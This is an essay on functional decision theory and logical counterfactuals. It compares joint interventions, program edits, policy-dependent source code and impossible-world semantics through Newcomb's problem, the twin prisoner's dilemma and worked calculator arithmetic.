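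This has some force, but it overlooks that Andy's program has only one output for the input he has. If that output is "defect", two computers that both work will both defect, and mutual cooperation takes two malfunctions where Andy's cooperating alone takes one. Lewis's way of ranking possible worlds would count a few extra neurons firing in one head as a smaller departure from actuality than the same event in two heads. Anyone who prefers the joint supposition has to care more about keeping the copies in agreement than about keeping malfunctions to a minimum. Causal abstraction specifies the consequences of either change and does not rank them. (Someone could avoid the second malfunction by editing Andy's program before the experimenters copied it, but then both players would be running a different program.)

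Abram Demski, a decision theorist who favours theories of this family, suggests in his reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that an agent might find out by experiment which supposition to use. He imagines a robot that plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. The robot would probably find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on different computers and are causally independent.

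A robot playing against a simulation of itself would probably learn from its own tests to treat both moves as one variable. Suppose that it tests its influence by picking moves with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces random-looking numbers from a starting value. The simulation has the same generator and starting value, so it picks the same moves. In the robot's records, every change in its own move comes with the same change in its opponent's, as it would if the robot had successfully intervened. But an intervention has to come from outside the system, and the programmers copied this generator along with the rest of the robot. If each machine drew its numbers from electrical noise in its own circuits, the moves would stop matching. Demski himself warns that an agent who learned such a structure from naive tests would have done so by accident, and that it might not be the structure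 functional decision theory needs.

### Wentworth's argument that a box around one copy leaks

The case for a shared variable has so far depended on monetary payoffs. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth (2020) looks for a reason to use one that does not start from what an agent ought to do. He considers two instances of the same source code, in the same environment, whose choices together determine the outcome.

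Calling a piece of running code an agent is an abstraction that ignores the code's loops, function calls and arithmetic, and keeps only the statement that its output maximizes some objective given its input. According to Wentworth, an abstraction is valid if, given the variables it keeps, the details it discards in one component are independent of the details in distant components. For example, astronomers can treat far-apart stars as points because, once they know each star's mass, position and momentum, the motion of plasma in one gives them no further information about the plasma in another.

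Two instances of the same code fail this test. The discarded details of one are the same as the discarded details of the other, and the coarse description does not account for the match. Wentworth treats the structure of the code as something that could have varied, and compares the instances to two organisms of one species, where the genome of one contains information about the genome of the other. If we draw a box around one instance and call its contents an agent, the abstraction "leaks". If we draw the box around both instances and their source code, no matching details remain outside it. (The contents must still maximize something. We cannot put every copy of an arbitrary script in a box and call the result an agent.)

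Two calculators of the same make, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, illustrate the leak. Suppose the onlooker knows only that each multiplies 678 by 987. If she opens the one in Mongolia and finds the partial product 4746 in a certain register, she should expect to find it in the same register on Neptune, even though the description "it multiplies 678 by 987" doesn't include partial products.

This test and the one for causal abstraction both compare a direct route with a detour through a coarse model. In this test, as a discussion under the post describes it, the detour goes from the details of one star to its coarse variables, then to the coarse variables of another star, and then to that star's details. The result should match what an astronomer could infer about the second star directly from the details of the first. Each step is an inference from something observed, whereas the test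 for causal abstraction starts with an overwrite. The onlooker learns something about Neptune by finding 4746 in the Mongolian register, but not by writing 4747 there. A model with a separate variable for each calculator correctly predicts the results of all such overwrites. Wentworth has therefore found a fault in what a one-copy model lets us infer, but the model can still be right about every intervention.

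Wentworth acknowledges that it is unclear why the agent should care about the leak, since the outcome of the game depends only on what the instances output, and the leaked details concern how they compute it. He tentatively answers that we want to treat the agent's own behaviour as unknown to it, because an agent that can foresee its output runs into paradoxes. For an agent that does not know what it will do, the match between two pieces of code is evidence that their outputs will match too. He finds this answer unsatisfying, partly because he had hoped to avoid uncertainty about logical facts. The answer also puts the agent back in the position of the onlooker, who is right to expect matching displays but cannot change one by changing the other.

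The other gap concerns copies that arose independently. Two species might evolve different brains that happen to compute the same function. Their details are uncorrelated, so nothing leaks from a box around one of them, and Wentworth's argument gives no reason to include the other. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares meant their theory to cover such cases, as their example of a human calculator and an alien one shows. Wentworth defers to Demski, who argues that a decision theory should account for agents whose behaviour matches for a reason, but not necessarily for agents that merely happen to have the same code.

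A joint intervention does not require the calculators to share a history, since technicians can overwrite a human and an alien calculator as easily as two from one factory. This makes it too easy to justify a shared variable. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. We could let one variable stand for both colours, count painting both calculators green as an intervention on it, and exclude any repainting of only one. The abstraction condition would hold for the remaining interventions, although neither colour depends on the other.

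If we type new numbers into both calculators, the displays change together, and the equation J = X × Y correctly predicts the result for millions of inputs. Nothing comparable predicts the colours. The agreement across inputs is good evidence that the calculators run equivalent programs, but it all comes from runs in which nobody tampered with just one of them.

Copies can disagree even when they work properly. Wentworth notes that an agent may need to randomize so that its details become independent of another instance's. If Andy and his copy each decide by tossing their own coin, they will make different choices half the time, so a shared variable could stand only for the probability p of cooperating, not for a single act. Setting p for both players gives each an expected $1,000 + p × $999,000, so cooperating for certain is still best.

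In an earlier post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth requires counterfactuals on an agent's map to correspond to counterfactuals in the world. He also requires the agent to recognize itself and its copies, but he doesn't say how it should treat the copies. The joint intervention and the single one both meet the requirement about counterfactuals, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

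### When two processes count as copies

Andy and his copy start with the same program and the same input, but Yudkowsky and Soares also apply their theory to people who resemble each other less closely. In one example, an agent can spend $1,000 to vote, and she receives $1,000,000 only if she and nine others all vote. If nobody else is voting, changing only her vote loses her $1,000, while changing all ten votes gains her $999,000. If she already expects the other nine to vote, even a causal decision theorist votes. In another example, a person hates exercise and values skipping a session at $1,000, but values getting fit, which takes a few dozen sessions, at $1,000,000. She goes to the gym today because she will face much the same decision next week. The ten voters have different brains, and the gym-goer has different memories each week, so using one variable for all these runs requires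 someone to specify which differences to ignore.

A pragmatic version of functional decision theory does without a general answer. It counts two processes as equivalent only when the agent can build the equivalence, by relabelling the inputs and outputs of one process to obtain those of the other. Let f describe what the agent does with each input, and g what the other process does. She needs a relabelling r for inputs and a relabelling s for outputs such that, for every input x that matters:

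```
g(r(x)) = s(f(x))
```

She may group outputs whose differences don't matter, and she may leave some unlabeled. Against an exact copy she could match every passing thought, but she only needs to know that both players will cooperate or both will defect.

Such an agent starts from the behaviour that causal decision theory recommends. She then uses whatever proofs, tests or common sense the case allows to look for equivalences that she has good reason to believe and could benefit from. If she finds one, she calculates what would happen if she behaved differently and the other process matched her, and she changes her behaviour if the outcome would be better. If she finds none, she follows causal decision theory. So she cooperates with a copy, but she smokes in the lesion problem because she cannot build an equivalence between her decision and a lesion.

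In effect, this agent imagines a joint intervention that replaces f with another pattern of behaviour and g with the relabelled version of it. Both processes could have behaved differently, so she supposes nothing impossible. But she built the equivalence by studying f and g as they are, and an overwrite in one room would break it. When she assumes that the match would survive a change in her own behaviour, she is choosing the joint supposition over the single one, and building the equivalence does not justify that choice. A predictor can also exploit this assumption and defeat the method by rewarding her for picking her second-best option, as the method's defenders admit.

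The philosopher MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. For 678 × 987 it displays −669186. If the sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the product. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the product and only the notation differs. According to MacAskill, there are only two physical processes, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret what they display. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation of an agent, so functional decision theory would recommend one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

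One answer in the comments on the critique is that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic (a simple relabelling turns one into the other), and nobody has to decide whether they are "the same". A simulation that outputs its choice in French still determines what the predictor puts in the box. It also differs in weight and power use, but those differences don't affect the problem. Some defenders add that the foreign calculator must work out the product before it can reverse the sign, so it depends on the product either way. One could just as well say that our calculator works out the foreign answer and then reverses the sign. But if all that matters is that each output fixes the other, neither device has to come first.

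The prisoner's dilemma suggests that the relabelling answer is right about pairs of devices. Suppose someone has reversed a wire in the copy's computer, so that the signal for "cooperate" makes the copy defect. We may say that the copy runs Andy's algorithm in a different notation, or that it runs the opposite algorithm. Under either description, the wiring determines what Andy gets. He gets nothing if experimenters set both signals to "cooperate", and $1,001,000 if they set both to "defect".

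MacAskill's worry is harder to answer when there are too many equivalences. He observes that most accounts of physical computation allow one process to run many algorithms at once, which is again the objection from unrestricted maps. Suppose part of the US economy were isomorphic to Fiona's decision algorithm. When she imagined a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and this could outweigh everything else in her calculation. The pragmatic theory would ignore the economy unless she could understand the equivalence and benefit from it, and nobody has proposed an equivalence she could use. This rule is sensible for an agent with limited knowledge, but it makes the list of copies depend partly on what she can find out. Two people facing the same predictor could therefore follow the theory correctly and choose differently.

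In his reply to MacAskill, Demski accepts that a good account should not have the economy on its list. He makes two points in the theory's defence. First, a Bayesian already regards the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and might regard logical counterfactuals the same way. Second, anyone who thinks that an organism's suffering depends on the computations in its brain already needs facts about which computations are running. The second point shows that other people share the problem, but it does not solve it. As for the first, subjectivity may be acceptable for a variable in someone's model, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Fiona's theory tracks a real difference between predictors and lesions.

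### What the list of devices leaves out

These difficulties are manageable, at least for deliberate copies. Andy and his copy have the same program because the experimenters copied it, and the meaning of each output is clear from what the computer does next. So we can say that if someone had set both outputs to "cooperate", each player would have received $1,000,000. This is an ordinary counterfactual about two computers. Someone could have set the outputs this way, and a suitably equipped laboratory could test the claim.

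The copies do not have to run at the same time. In the version of Newcomb's problem with Andy and a copy, the copy chooses at 7 a.m. and Andy at 8 a.m. If his program takes both boxes, he gets $1,000. If experimenters change only his output to "one box", he opens an empty box. If they change both outputs, he gets $1,000,000. So an agent who evaluated her options by joint intervention would agree with Fiona in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, without needing a node for the value of a function.

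However, joint intervention changes only the devices on the list, so a third copy of Andy in another building would still defect. It also can't reach a predictor who proves what Andy's program will do without running it, because that predictor has no copy of Andy's output to overwrite. Levinstein and Soares avoid these limits by supposing a different output for the function itself.

Even if we extended the list to every device that ever runs the program on that input, we would still have only a claim about devices. If technicians rigged every calculator ever built to show 669168 for 678 × 987, all the calculators would agree on a wrong answer, since the product is 669186.

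## The view that a contingent supposition can take its place

A technician who wants a different output can also change the program. The small processor that adds three numbers keeps its instructions in memory, so he can overwrite the instruction for the second addition with one for subtraction. Until someone changes it back, the machine computes h(x, y, z) = x + y − z instead of f(x, y, z) = x + y + z. Given 2, 3 and 4, it now outputs (2 + 3) − 4 = 1. Like the engineer's overwrite, this edit doesn't change any value of either function.

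We can represent the edit in a causal model by adding a variable F for the function that the device computes, with T = F(X, Y, Z). The possible values of F are functions, and which one the device computes is contingent. The intervention do(F = h) replaces the function that the device computes with h.

Several writers have hoped that a change of this kind could replace Fiona's impossible supposition. Her decision function d outputs "one box" for her actual input x, so it is impossible for d(x) to be "two boxes". But her brain could have computed a different function, e, which agrees with d on every input except x, where it outputs "two boxes". She could imagine that instead.

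What follows from such an edit in Newcomb's problem depends on its timing. If the predictor examines the program Fiona is running and is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

```
no edit, one box:              0.99 × $1,000,000                      =  $990,000
edit before the examination:   0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000      =   $11,000
edit after the examination:    0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000      =  $991,000
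```

The early edit gives the figure that Fiona obtained by setting a logical node to "two boxes". The late edit gives Carl's extra $1,000. A laboratory could test both figures. So Fiona can make her recommendation without a counterpossible if she has a reason to imagine the early edit rather than the late one.

### Being another kind of agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, wonders why they chose to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Philosophers call this a *centred* proposition because it concerns who the thinker is as well as what the world is like. It is contingent, since some possible agents do choose A.

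Those agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is certain she follows their theory, and they hold this fixed whatever she supposes. Schwarz finds no argument for the assumption in their paper. Without it, the contradiction disappears, because d keeps its value and Fiona imagines being someone who computes a different function.

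In Newcomb's problem, the natural way to develop the suggestion favours taking one box. If Fiona had been the two-boxing kind when the predictor examined her, box B would probably be empty. Supposing only a different *act* works differently. If box B is in fact empty and we ask what she would find if she took it alone, the natural answer in English, according to Schwarz, is an empty box. He allows that when a predictor is very reliable, we can also hear the question in a "backtracking" sense, in which a different act would mean a different past and so a full box. Supposing a different kind of agent makes that reference to the past explicit.

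Schwarz makes the suggestion in passing and takes both boxes himself, so he leaves open what else the agent should hold fixed. She might ask what she would expect if she *learned* that she was the one-boxing kind. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* that asking this question turns functional decision theory into a form of evidential decision theory. Suppose that the predictor ignores how people reason and only checks whether they have a gene that is common among two-boxers. If Fiona learned that she was disposed to take one box, she would conclude that she probably lacks the gene and that box B is full. She would therefore take one box, although functional decision theorists say she should take both. By the same reasoning, she would give up smoking in the lesion problem.

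Counting only what she would learn about other algorithms doesn't help. In Bentham's Bulldog's version of the example, the lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks for it and damages the health of anyone who has it. The harm now comes from an algorithm whose output is correlated with her decision, so she again gives up smoking.

The objection applies to learning but not to editing. Editing Fiona's program doesn't change her genes, so it doesn't change a prediction based only on them. Editing a smoker's program doesn't remove a lesion either. So if Fiona supposes an edit, she takes one box when the predictor reads her program, takes two when the predictor reads her genes, and smokes in the lesion case.

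Experimenters could also check these claims. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which sets out the version of the theory that relies on relabelling inputs and outputs, recommends randomised trials to test whether a predictor tracks people's decision process or a superficial correlate such as a gene. No experiment could test this for Fiona's logical node, but if the node stands for her program instead, experimenters can edit many agents' programs at random and see which predictions change.

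### Intervening on the decision rule

A graph for this purpose needs a variable for the program as well as one for the act. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give every ordinary variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of an agent's act is her *decision rule*, which plays the same role as F in the model of the processor.

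In their graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the act, and another runs from the rule to the mechanism of the prediction, which in turn has an arrow to the prediction. A causal decision theorist sets only the act, which does not change the prediction. An agent who sets the rule changes both the act and the prediction, so she takes one box.

But "setting the rule" can mean two things. Suppose the rule is the result of compiling the agent's source code, that is, translating it into instructions that a machine can run. A *physical* intervention changes the result only on the agent's machine, while a *logical* intervention changes it on every machine that compiles the code. The two have the same consequences in Newcomb's problem, but not in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, because the twin's machine compiles the same code separately and only a logical intervention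 changes the result there.

```
                                    Newcomb's problem    twin prisoner's dilemma
set the act                         two boxes            defect
set the rule, physical model        one box              defect
set the rule, logical model         one box              cooperate
```

MacDermott and colleagues call the theory in the middle row updateless causal decision theory. (An *updateless* theory chooses a rule without first taking account of what the agent has observed, which makes no difference in these two problems.) They conclude that choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough to produce cooperation.

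The predictor and the twin differ in the middle row because the predictor gets her information from the agent, whereas the twin gets its rule from the source code. This distinction can be hard to maintain. When experimenters copied Andy at 7 a.m. and filled the box according to the copy's choice, the copy was both a predictor and a twin. An edit to Andy's program at 6:30 would change both choices, but an edit at 7:30 would change only his. Anyone who draws a graph with a single variable for his rule, and an arrow from it to the prediction, is assuming that the edit comes before 7.

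We can also get cooperation in the physical model by intervening earlier, on the source code. If someone edits the code before either machine compiles it, both twins will follow the new rule. This has the same effect as overwriting both outputs, but it requires only one change. It fails when there is no shared code to edit, as with the calculators that humans and aliens built independently, or two agents who arrived at the same decision theory on different planets.

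The physical model does have the advantage that researchers know how to obtain one. MacDermott and colleagues propose assigning decision rules at random to similar agents who face the same problem and recording how they fare. They write that nobody can yet say, "even in principle", how an agent could find out what she needs to know for logical interventions. They suggest that conditioning on the rule, instead of intervening on it, would probably be adequate. An agent who did so would cooperate with her twin, and they think she would depart from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion to argue against evidential decision theory, so they can hardly accept a substitute that fails there.

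### A robot that reads its own source code

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns that its source code is A. It then takes action X, although it had the sense that it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. To imagine having taken Y while running A, it must now imagine that A outputs something it does not output on those observations.

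Taylor considers this a mistake about what to hold fixed. A *policy* assigns an action to every series of observations that the robot might make, and one program cannot produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, and so would its source code. It would have inspected its own code and found B instead of A. In this imagined case, every program keeps its actual output, but the robot has a different program.

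On Taylor's account, the source code that the robot reads depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading the code. This is an unusual view of observation, because we normally assume that what an agent sees can depend only on what it has already done. The account implies that the robot should take one box in Newcomb's problem. A robot that takes both boxes has different source code from one that takes one, and a predictor who has examined the two-boxing robot's code has left box B empty.

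Taylor agrees with a commenter that the supposition doesn't determine which program B is, but replies that in most decision problems it doesn't matter. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, an accurate predictor makes the same prediction for every program that takes both boxes. Another commenter proposes A′, which is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts A′ as the version that changes the source code least. A′ corresponds to the edit that turned d into e.

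A harder problem is that someone wrote the robot's program. If the robot had run B, something about its programmers must have been different, and Taylor accepts such differences all the way back in time. Some readers have worried that this could lead a robot to choose badly. Suppose that a robot has chosen a thousand times between a path on the left worth $10 and a path on the right worth $5, and has always gone left. To evaluate going right, it must suppose that its program goes right even after all that experience. The likeliest explanation may be that its programmers lived in a world where the path on the right sometimes pays $100. The robot would then go right because of a prize that doesn't exist in its own world.

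An edit avoids this problem because it doesn't change the earlier history. A′ replaces A in the machine, but the programmers are the same and the path on the right still pays $5. To produce functional decision theory's answer in Newcomb's problem, however, the edit must come before the predictor examines the agent. Someone has to stipulate how far back the difference goes, which must be far enough to change the prediction but not so far that it changes the agent's genes or the payoffs.

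### Predictors of the function and predictors of the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a contingent supposition and rejected it. They describe FDT′, a variant of their theory in which agents ask what would happen if they made their decisions using a different function. An FDT′ agent has a set of candidate functions. She works out how much utility she would get by implementing each one and then does what the best of them would do. Her actual decision function, d, carries out this search and isn't in the set.

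They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the output of d. If the agent imagines implementing some other function g, the prediction about d stays the same and no longer matches her act. To restore the match, she must imagine a world in which everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like g. She then needs a way to work out what would follow if d behaved differently, which is what she was trying to avoid.

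The force of this objection depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose she examines whichever agent comes into the room and works out what that agent will do. If Fiona had been running g, the predictor would have examined g and predicted its output. We don't have to imagine d behaving like g. The description "the function that this agent computes" picks out a different function in the imagined case, just as "the function that the Mongolian calculator computes" would if someone had installed another program. So the objection does not defeat Schwarz's supposition, Taylor's, or the early edit in the usual version of Newcomb's problem.

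It does work against them if the prediction depends on d itself. For example, the predictor may never have examined Fiona, but may have read that she follows functional decision theory and worked out d(x) from a textbook. If Fiona had been running g, the textbook would still have described d, and the prediction would have been the same. Similarly, a twin who runs d for independent reasons would still have been running d if Fiona had been running g. This is why setting the rule in a physical model leads to defection.

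An FDT′ agent calculates how she would fare if she implemented g, but the predictor actually examined d. This mismatch does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because d does whatever the best candidate would do. So d(x) is also "one box", and an accurate predictor of d fills the box. The mismatch would do harm if the predictor punished people for running d regardless of what d outputs, but then no method of choosing an act could help them.

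*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) offers a more general way to avoid the objection. If the agent's function f gives a for input x, and she wants to consider b, she looks for a function f′ that gives b for x and otherwise resembles f. She substitutes f′ into every process linked to her decision, including the predictor's model of her. The prediction changes because the predictor now has a model of f′, while f(x) is still a. The method also applies to the textbook and the independent twin, since she can imagine that the book describes f′ and the twin runs it.

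Chris_Leong doesn't say how closely f′ must resemble f. His method removes the impossible supposition, but a larger difficulty is that someone must still list the processes that depend on the function. He takes this list from subjunctive dependence, the relation that Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find.

A proposal by a software developer who writes as reavowed makes the substitution more exact. It describes the whole situation as a program in which the agent's own program, A, occurs as a part. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor might look like this:

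```
prediction = A()
box_B      = 1000000 if prediction is "one box", otherwise 0
payoff     = box_B, plus 1000 if A() is "two boxes"
```

To evaluate an action, the agent replaces every part that is provably equivalent to A with a program that always returns that action, then runs the result. She never assumes that A returns something it doesn't. Replacing both occurrences of A with "one box" gives $1,000,000, and replacing both with "two boxes" gives $1,000.

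The substitution has to apply to the program as written. If the agent may first rewrite the program as any equivalent one, reavowed warns, she can get whatever answer she likes. Suppose that A returns 0 and the payoff is 5 whatever she does. The payoff also equals 5 + 100 × A(). If A is then replaced with a program that returns 1, the payoff becomes 105, and with another multiplier it could be any number. Two descriptions can both fit everything that actually happens and still imply different things about what would have happened, so the agent needs to know which one matches how the devices really work.

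In the discussion of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, the post that introduced the proposal, reavowed concedes that the proposal doesn't identify which physical structures implement a function. He replies that functional decision theory has the same problem, since its followers would have to recognise their decision function even if someone were computing it inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules.

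Even a complete list of linked processes would not settle whether Fiona should imagine an early change or a late one. Chris_Leong argues that Carl's way of imagining an act is inconsistent, because his agent is the defecting kind up to the moment of choice and then "magically" cooperates. He thinks this shortcut is usually harmless but fails when the past that would have had to differ includes something important, such as the agent the predictor examined. Carl can answer that a few extra neurons firing at the last moment would be odd but not inconsistent.

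Schwarz gives Carl a better answer. An engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime should care how predictors will treat it, and so consider early edits. But he thinks that for an agent already standing in front of the boxes, the circumstances that led there are generally irrelevant to which choice is right. Carl can therefore accept every figure for the early edit and still take both boxes.

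### Inference in place of counterfactuals

Taylor's other alternative, *counterfactual nonrealism*, uses neither different pasts nor different programs. It holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before she acts, the agent doesn't know what she will do, so she can reason about *material conditionals* such as "if I take one box, I get a million dollars". Such a conditional is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. The agent picks the action for which she can establish the best guaranteed result.

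One of the replies to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* applies this style of reasoning to twins. One player is in a red room and the other in a blue room. Both run functional decision theory, but in different programming languages, which are identical except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. The player in the red room assumes that her program cooperates there. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the computation gives another valid computation, so she deduces that the program also cooperates in the blue room. Translating it into the other language never changes its behaviour, so her twin cooperates. Likewise, she deduces that if she defects, her twin defects, so she cooperates. Against a predictor who runs an exact simulation of her, similar deductions lead her to take one box.

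This agent gets the cooperation that a physical change to one decision rule could not produce, and the objection to FDT′ doesn't apply because she never imagines using another function. But her conditionals are useful only while she doesn't know what she will choose. Once she knows that she takes one box, "if I take two boxes, I get a billion dollars" is also true, because its first part is false. An observer who has simulated her program already knows that she takes one box, and so can't use her conditionals to judge whether she chose well. Taylor calls this a sort of relativism, and moved from nonrealism towards policy-dependent source code partly because of it.

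The trouble can begin before the agent acts. A commenter on Taylor's post describes an agent that can accept or refuse a bet, and that refuses if it can prove the conditional "if I accept, I lose money". Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves, so they can write a sentence G that means "if this agent can prove G, then if it accepts, it loses money". The argument then runs as follows:

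1. Suppose that the agent can prove G.
2. Since it knows its own program, it can also prove that it can prove G.
3. From these two results, it proves that if it accepts, it loses money.
4. So it refuses the bet.
5. Since it doesn't accept, the conditional "if it accepts, it loses money" is true.
6. So if the agent can prove G, the conditional is true. But that is what G means, so G is true.

The agent can follow this argument too, so it proves G and refuses the bet, however good the bet is. The usual remedy is the *chicken rule*, which makes an agent do the opposite of anything it proves it will do. The commenter thinks this also fails in some cases. Taylor's robot is better protected, because a robot that accepts the bet would be running a different program, and a proof that program A refuses would not apply to that robot.

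### Discarding the suppositions that lead to contradiction

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use the contradictions instead of avoiding them. It starts from how little a false mathematical supposition specifies. "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" might mean that addition makes an exception for these two numbers, that "1048" names a different number, or that the digits after the equals sign are in base 16. If we instead take it literally, we can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 is not equal to itself.

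Ordinary logic lets us prove anything from a contradiction like this, and Schwarz uses the point against functional decision theory. If the theory in fact recommends one box, then from the supposition that it recommends two we can prove that box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes to use this as a test. For each option, we suppose that the theory recommends it and check whether a statement such as 0 = 1 becomes provable. If it does, that imagined world is "contaminated" and we discard it, which leaves only the option that the theory really recommends.

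The post acknowledges that the idea probably won't work. Nobody has written functional decision theory as a formal system with axioms. Failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove that none exists, and results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing limit what any general test could do. The post suggests that the theory might be narrow enough that these limits don't apply.

A perfect test would still not help Fiona choose. Because her program doesn't take two boxes, the test discards the world in which she does, without working out how much money she would have received there. Carl could run the same test on his own program. He would find that 0 = 1 is provable from the supposition that it takes one box, and would correctly conclude that it takes both.

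## Whether a false mathematical supposition has definite consequences

A third calculator sits next to the one in Mongolia. When someone enters 678 × 987, it multiplies 677 by 987 to get 668199, then adds 987 and displays 669186. If 678 × 987 were 669168, what would this calculator display?

The third calculator multiplies 677 by 987 and then adds 987. A reasonable answer is 669168, because the calculator is finding the product of 678 and 987 and so should agree with the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. But 669186 seems just as reasonable, because nobody has supposed a different answer for either of the steps it performs.

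Three facts of arithmetic link the product to the third display:

```
(a)  677 × 987 = 668199
(b)  668199 + 987 = 669186
(c)  678 × 987 = (677 × 987) + 987
```

Together they imply that the product is 669186. Anyone who supposes that it is 669168 must therefore give up at least one of them, and the display depends on which:

```
fact to give up    what replaces it                               third display
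(a)                677 × 987 = 668181                                669168
(b)                668199 + 987 = 669168                             669168
(c)                678 × 987 is 18 less than (677 × 987) + 987       669186
```

The supposition doesn't specify which fact to give up or how far the change should spread. If 677 × 987 were 668181, the rule in (c) would also make 676 × 987 too low by 18, and so on down to 1 × 987 = 969 and 0 × 987 = −18. To avoid this, we need an exception to the rule somewhere, and the supposition gives no reason to put it in one place rather than another.

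An onlooker who has not done any multiplication does not face this choice. If someone told her that the product was 669168, she would infer from (c) that 677 × 987 was 668181 and expect to see 669168 on all three displays. She faces the choice only when she knows all three facts and asks what would have been different.

Fiona needs an answer because a predictor can resemble the third calculator. Suppose the predictor runs a program quite unlike Fiona's decision function but provably gives the same output. Fiona will take one box and get $1,000,000. If her function instead had the output "two boxes", she would get $1,000 if the prediction changed with it and $1,001,000 if the prediction stayed the same. The *true* operator that Yudkowsky and Soares hoped for would have to determine which of these two figures is correct.

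### When every answer is true

The standard way to evaluate "if A were true, B would be true" is Lewis's method, which checks whether B is true in the most similar possible worlds where A is true. Robert Stalnaker's close variant assumes that there is always a single most similar world. When A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true, so none can be a counterexample, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. It is then true that the third calculator would display 669168, and the same claim is also true for 669186 or any other output.

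Philosophers call this view *vacuism*. Its best-known living defender is Timothy Williamson of Oxford (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren). In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson (2015) argues that some of these conditionals look false because we judge counterfactuals by a rule of thumb that sometimes misleads us. One such rule might be to reject "if A, not B" once we accept "if A, B". This works well when A is possible, but vacuists think both conditionals are true when A is impossible.

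*Williamson on counterpossibles*, a discussion of his view, presents one of his examples. Someone answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7 but mistakenly believes he answered "13". It seems false that he would have got the sum right if 5 + 7 were 13, and true that he would have got it wrong. Williamson replies that such examples tend to become unconvincing when we think them through.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley disagree with him, but in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017) they describe how this kind of collapse would go. Since 5 + 7 is 12, if it were also 13, then 12 would equal 13. Subtracting 12 from both sides makes 0 equal to 1. Any number multiplied by 0 is 0, and any number multiplied by 1 is itself, so if 0 were 1, all numbers would equal 0. Then 11 would equal 13, and the man's answer would have been right.

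Vacuism makes Fiona's calculation impossible, even if it is right about English. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky writes the expected utility of an action as a sum over outcomes, each weighted by the probability that it would follow if the agent's computation yielded that action. If the computation cannot yield the action, a vacuist must give each of these conditionals probability 1. The weights for the four possible payoffs in Newcomb's problem then add up to 4 instead of 1, so the sum is not an average.

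If Fiona added up the weighted payoffs anyway, she would get $0 + $1,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 = $2,002,000 for taking two boxes. That is more than she gets for the option she will actually take, and she could make it as large as she liked by adding more prizes to the list, such as a billion dollars. So a logical decision theorist who accepts vacuism must replace the ordinary conditional.

### Worlds in which arithmetic is different

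Many philosophers reject vacuism because of pairs of conditionals like the one Huang and Wen (2026) use in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*. Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend this common-sense verdict against Williamson's objections in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*.

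The usual way to allow false counterpossibles (counterfactuals with impossible antecedents) is to add *impossible worlds*, which are ways things could not have been. Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 ranking these worlds by similarity to ours, as Lewis ranked possible worlds, with every possible world more similar to ours than any impossible one. Ordinary counterfactuals then keep their usual truth values, because the closest worlds where their antecedents hold are still possible. Baron and colleagues list several other accounts that allow false counterpossibles, including one by Mark Jago.

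For the third calculator, there are at least three impossible worlds to rank, one for each fact we might give up. Nolan's condition places all of them further away than any possible world, but it doesn't rank them against each other. Lewis's criteria don't help much either, because they concern laws of nature and matches of particular fact. We could decide that the closest world is the one with the fewest changed products or the one that keeps the most general rules, but we would have to choose between those standards.

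Huang and Wen divide the impossible worlds more finely. Some obey classical logic but violate a metaphysical necessity, such as the fact that gold has atomic number 79. In others, logic itself fails, and each sentence is assigned a truth value independently of the others. They want us to reason normally about what would follow if gold had atomic number 50, without treating that supposition like an outright contradiction.

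If arithmetic is not part of logic, there can be worlds where classical logic holds and 678 × 987 is 669168. Since (c) is a rule of arithmetic, it will hold in some of these worlds and not in others. If arithmetic is part of logic, 678 × 987 can be 669168 only in worlds where logic fails, and there the truth of (c) has no connection with the truth of anything else.

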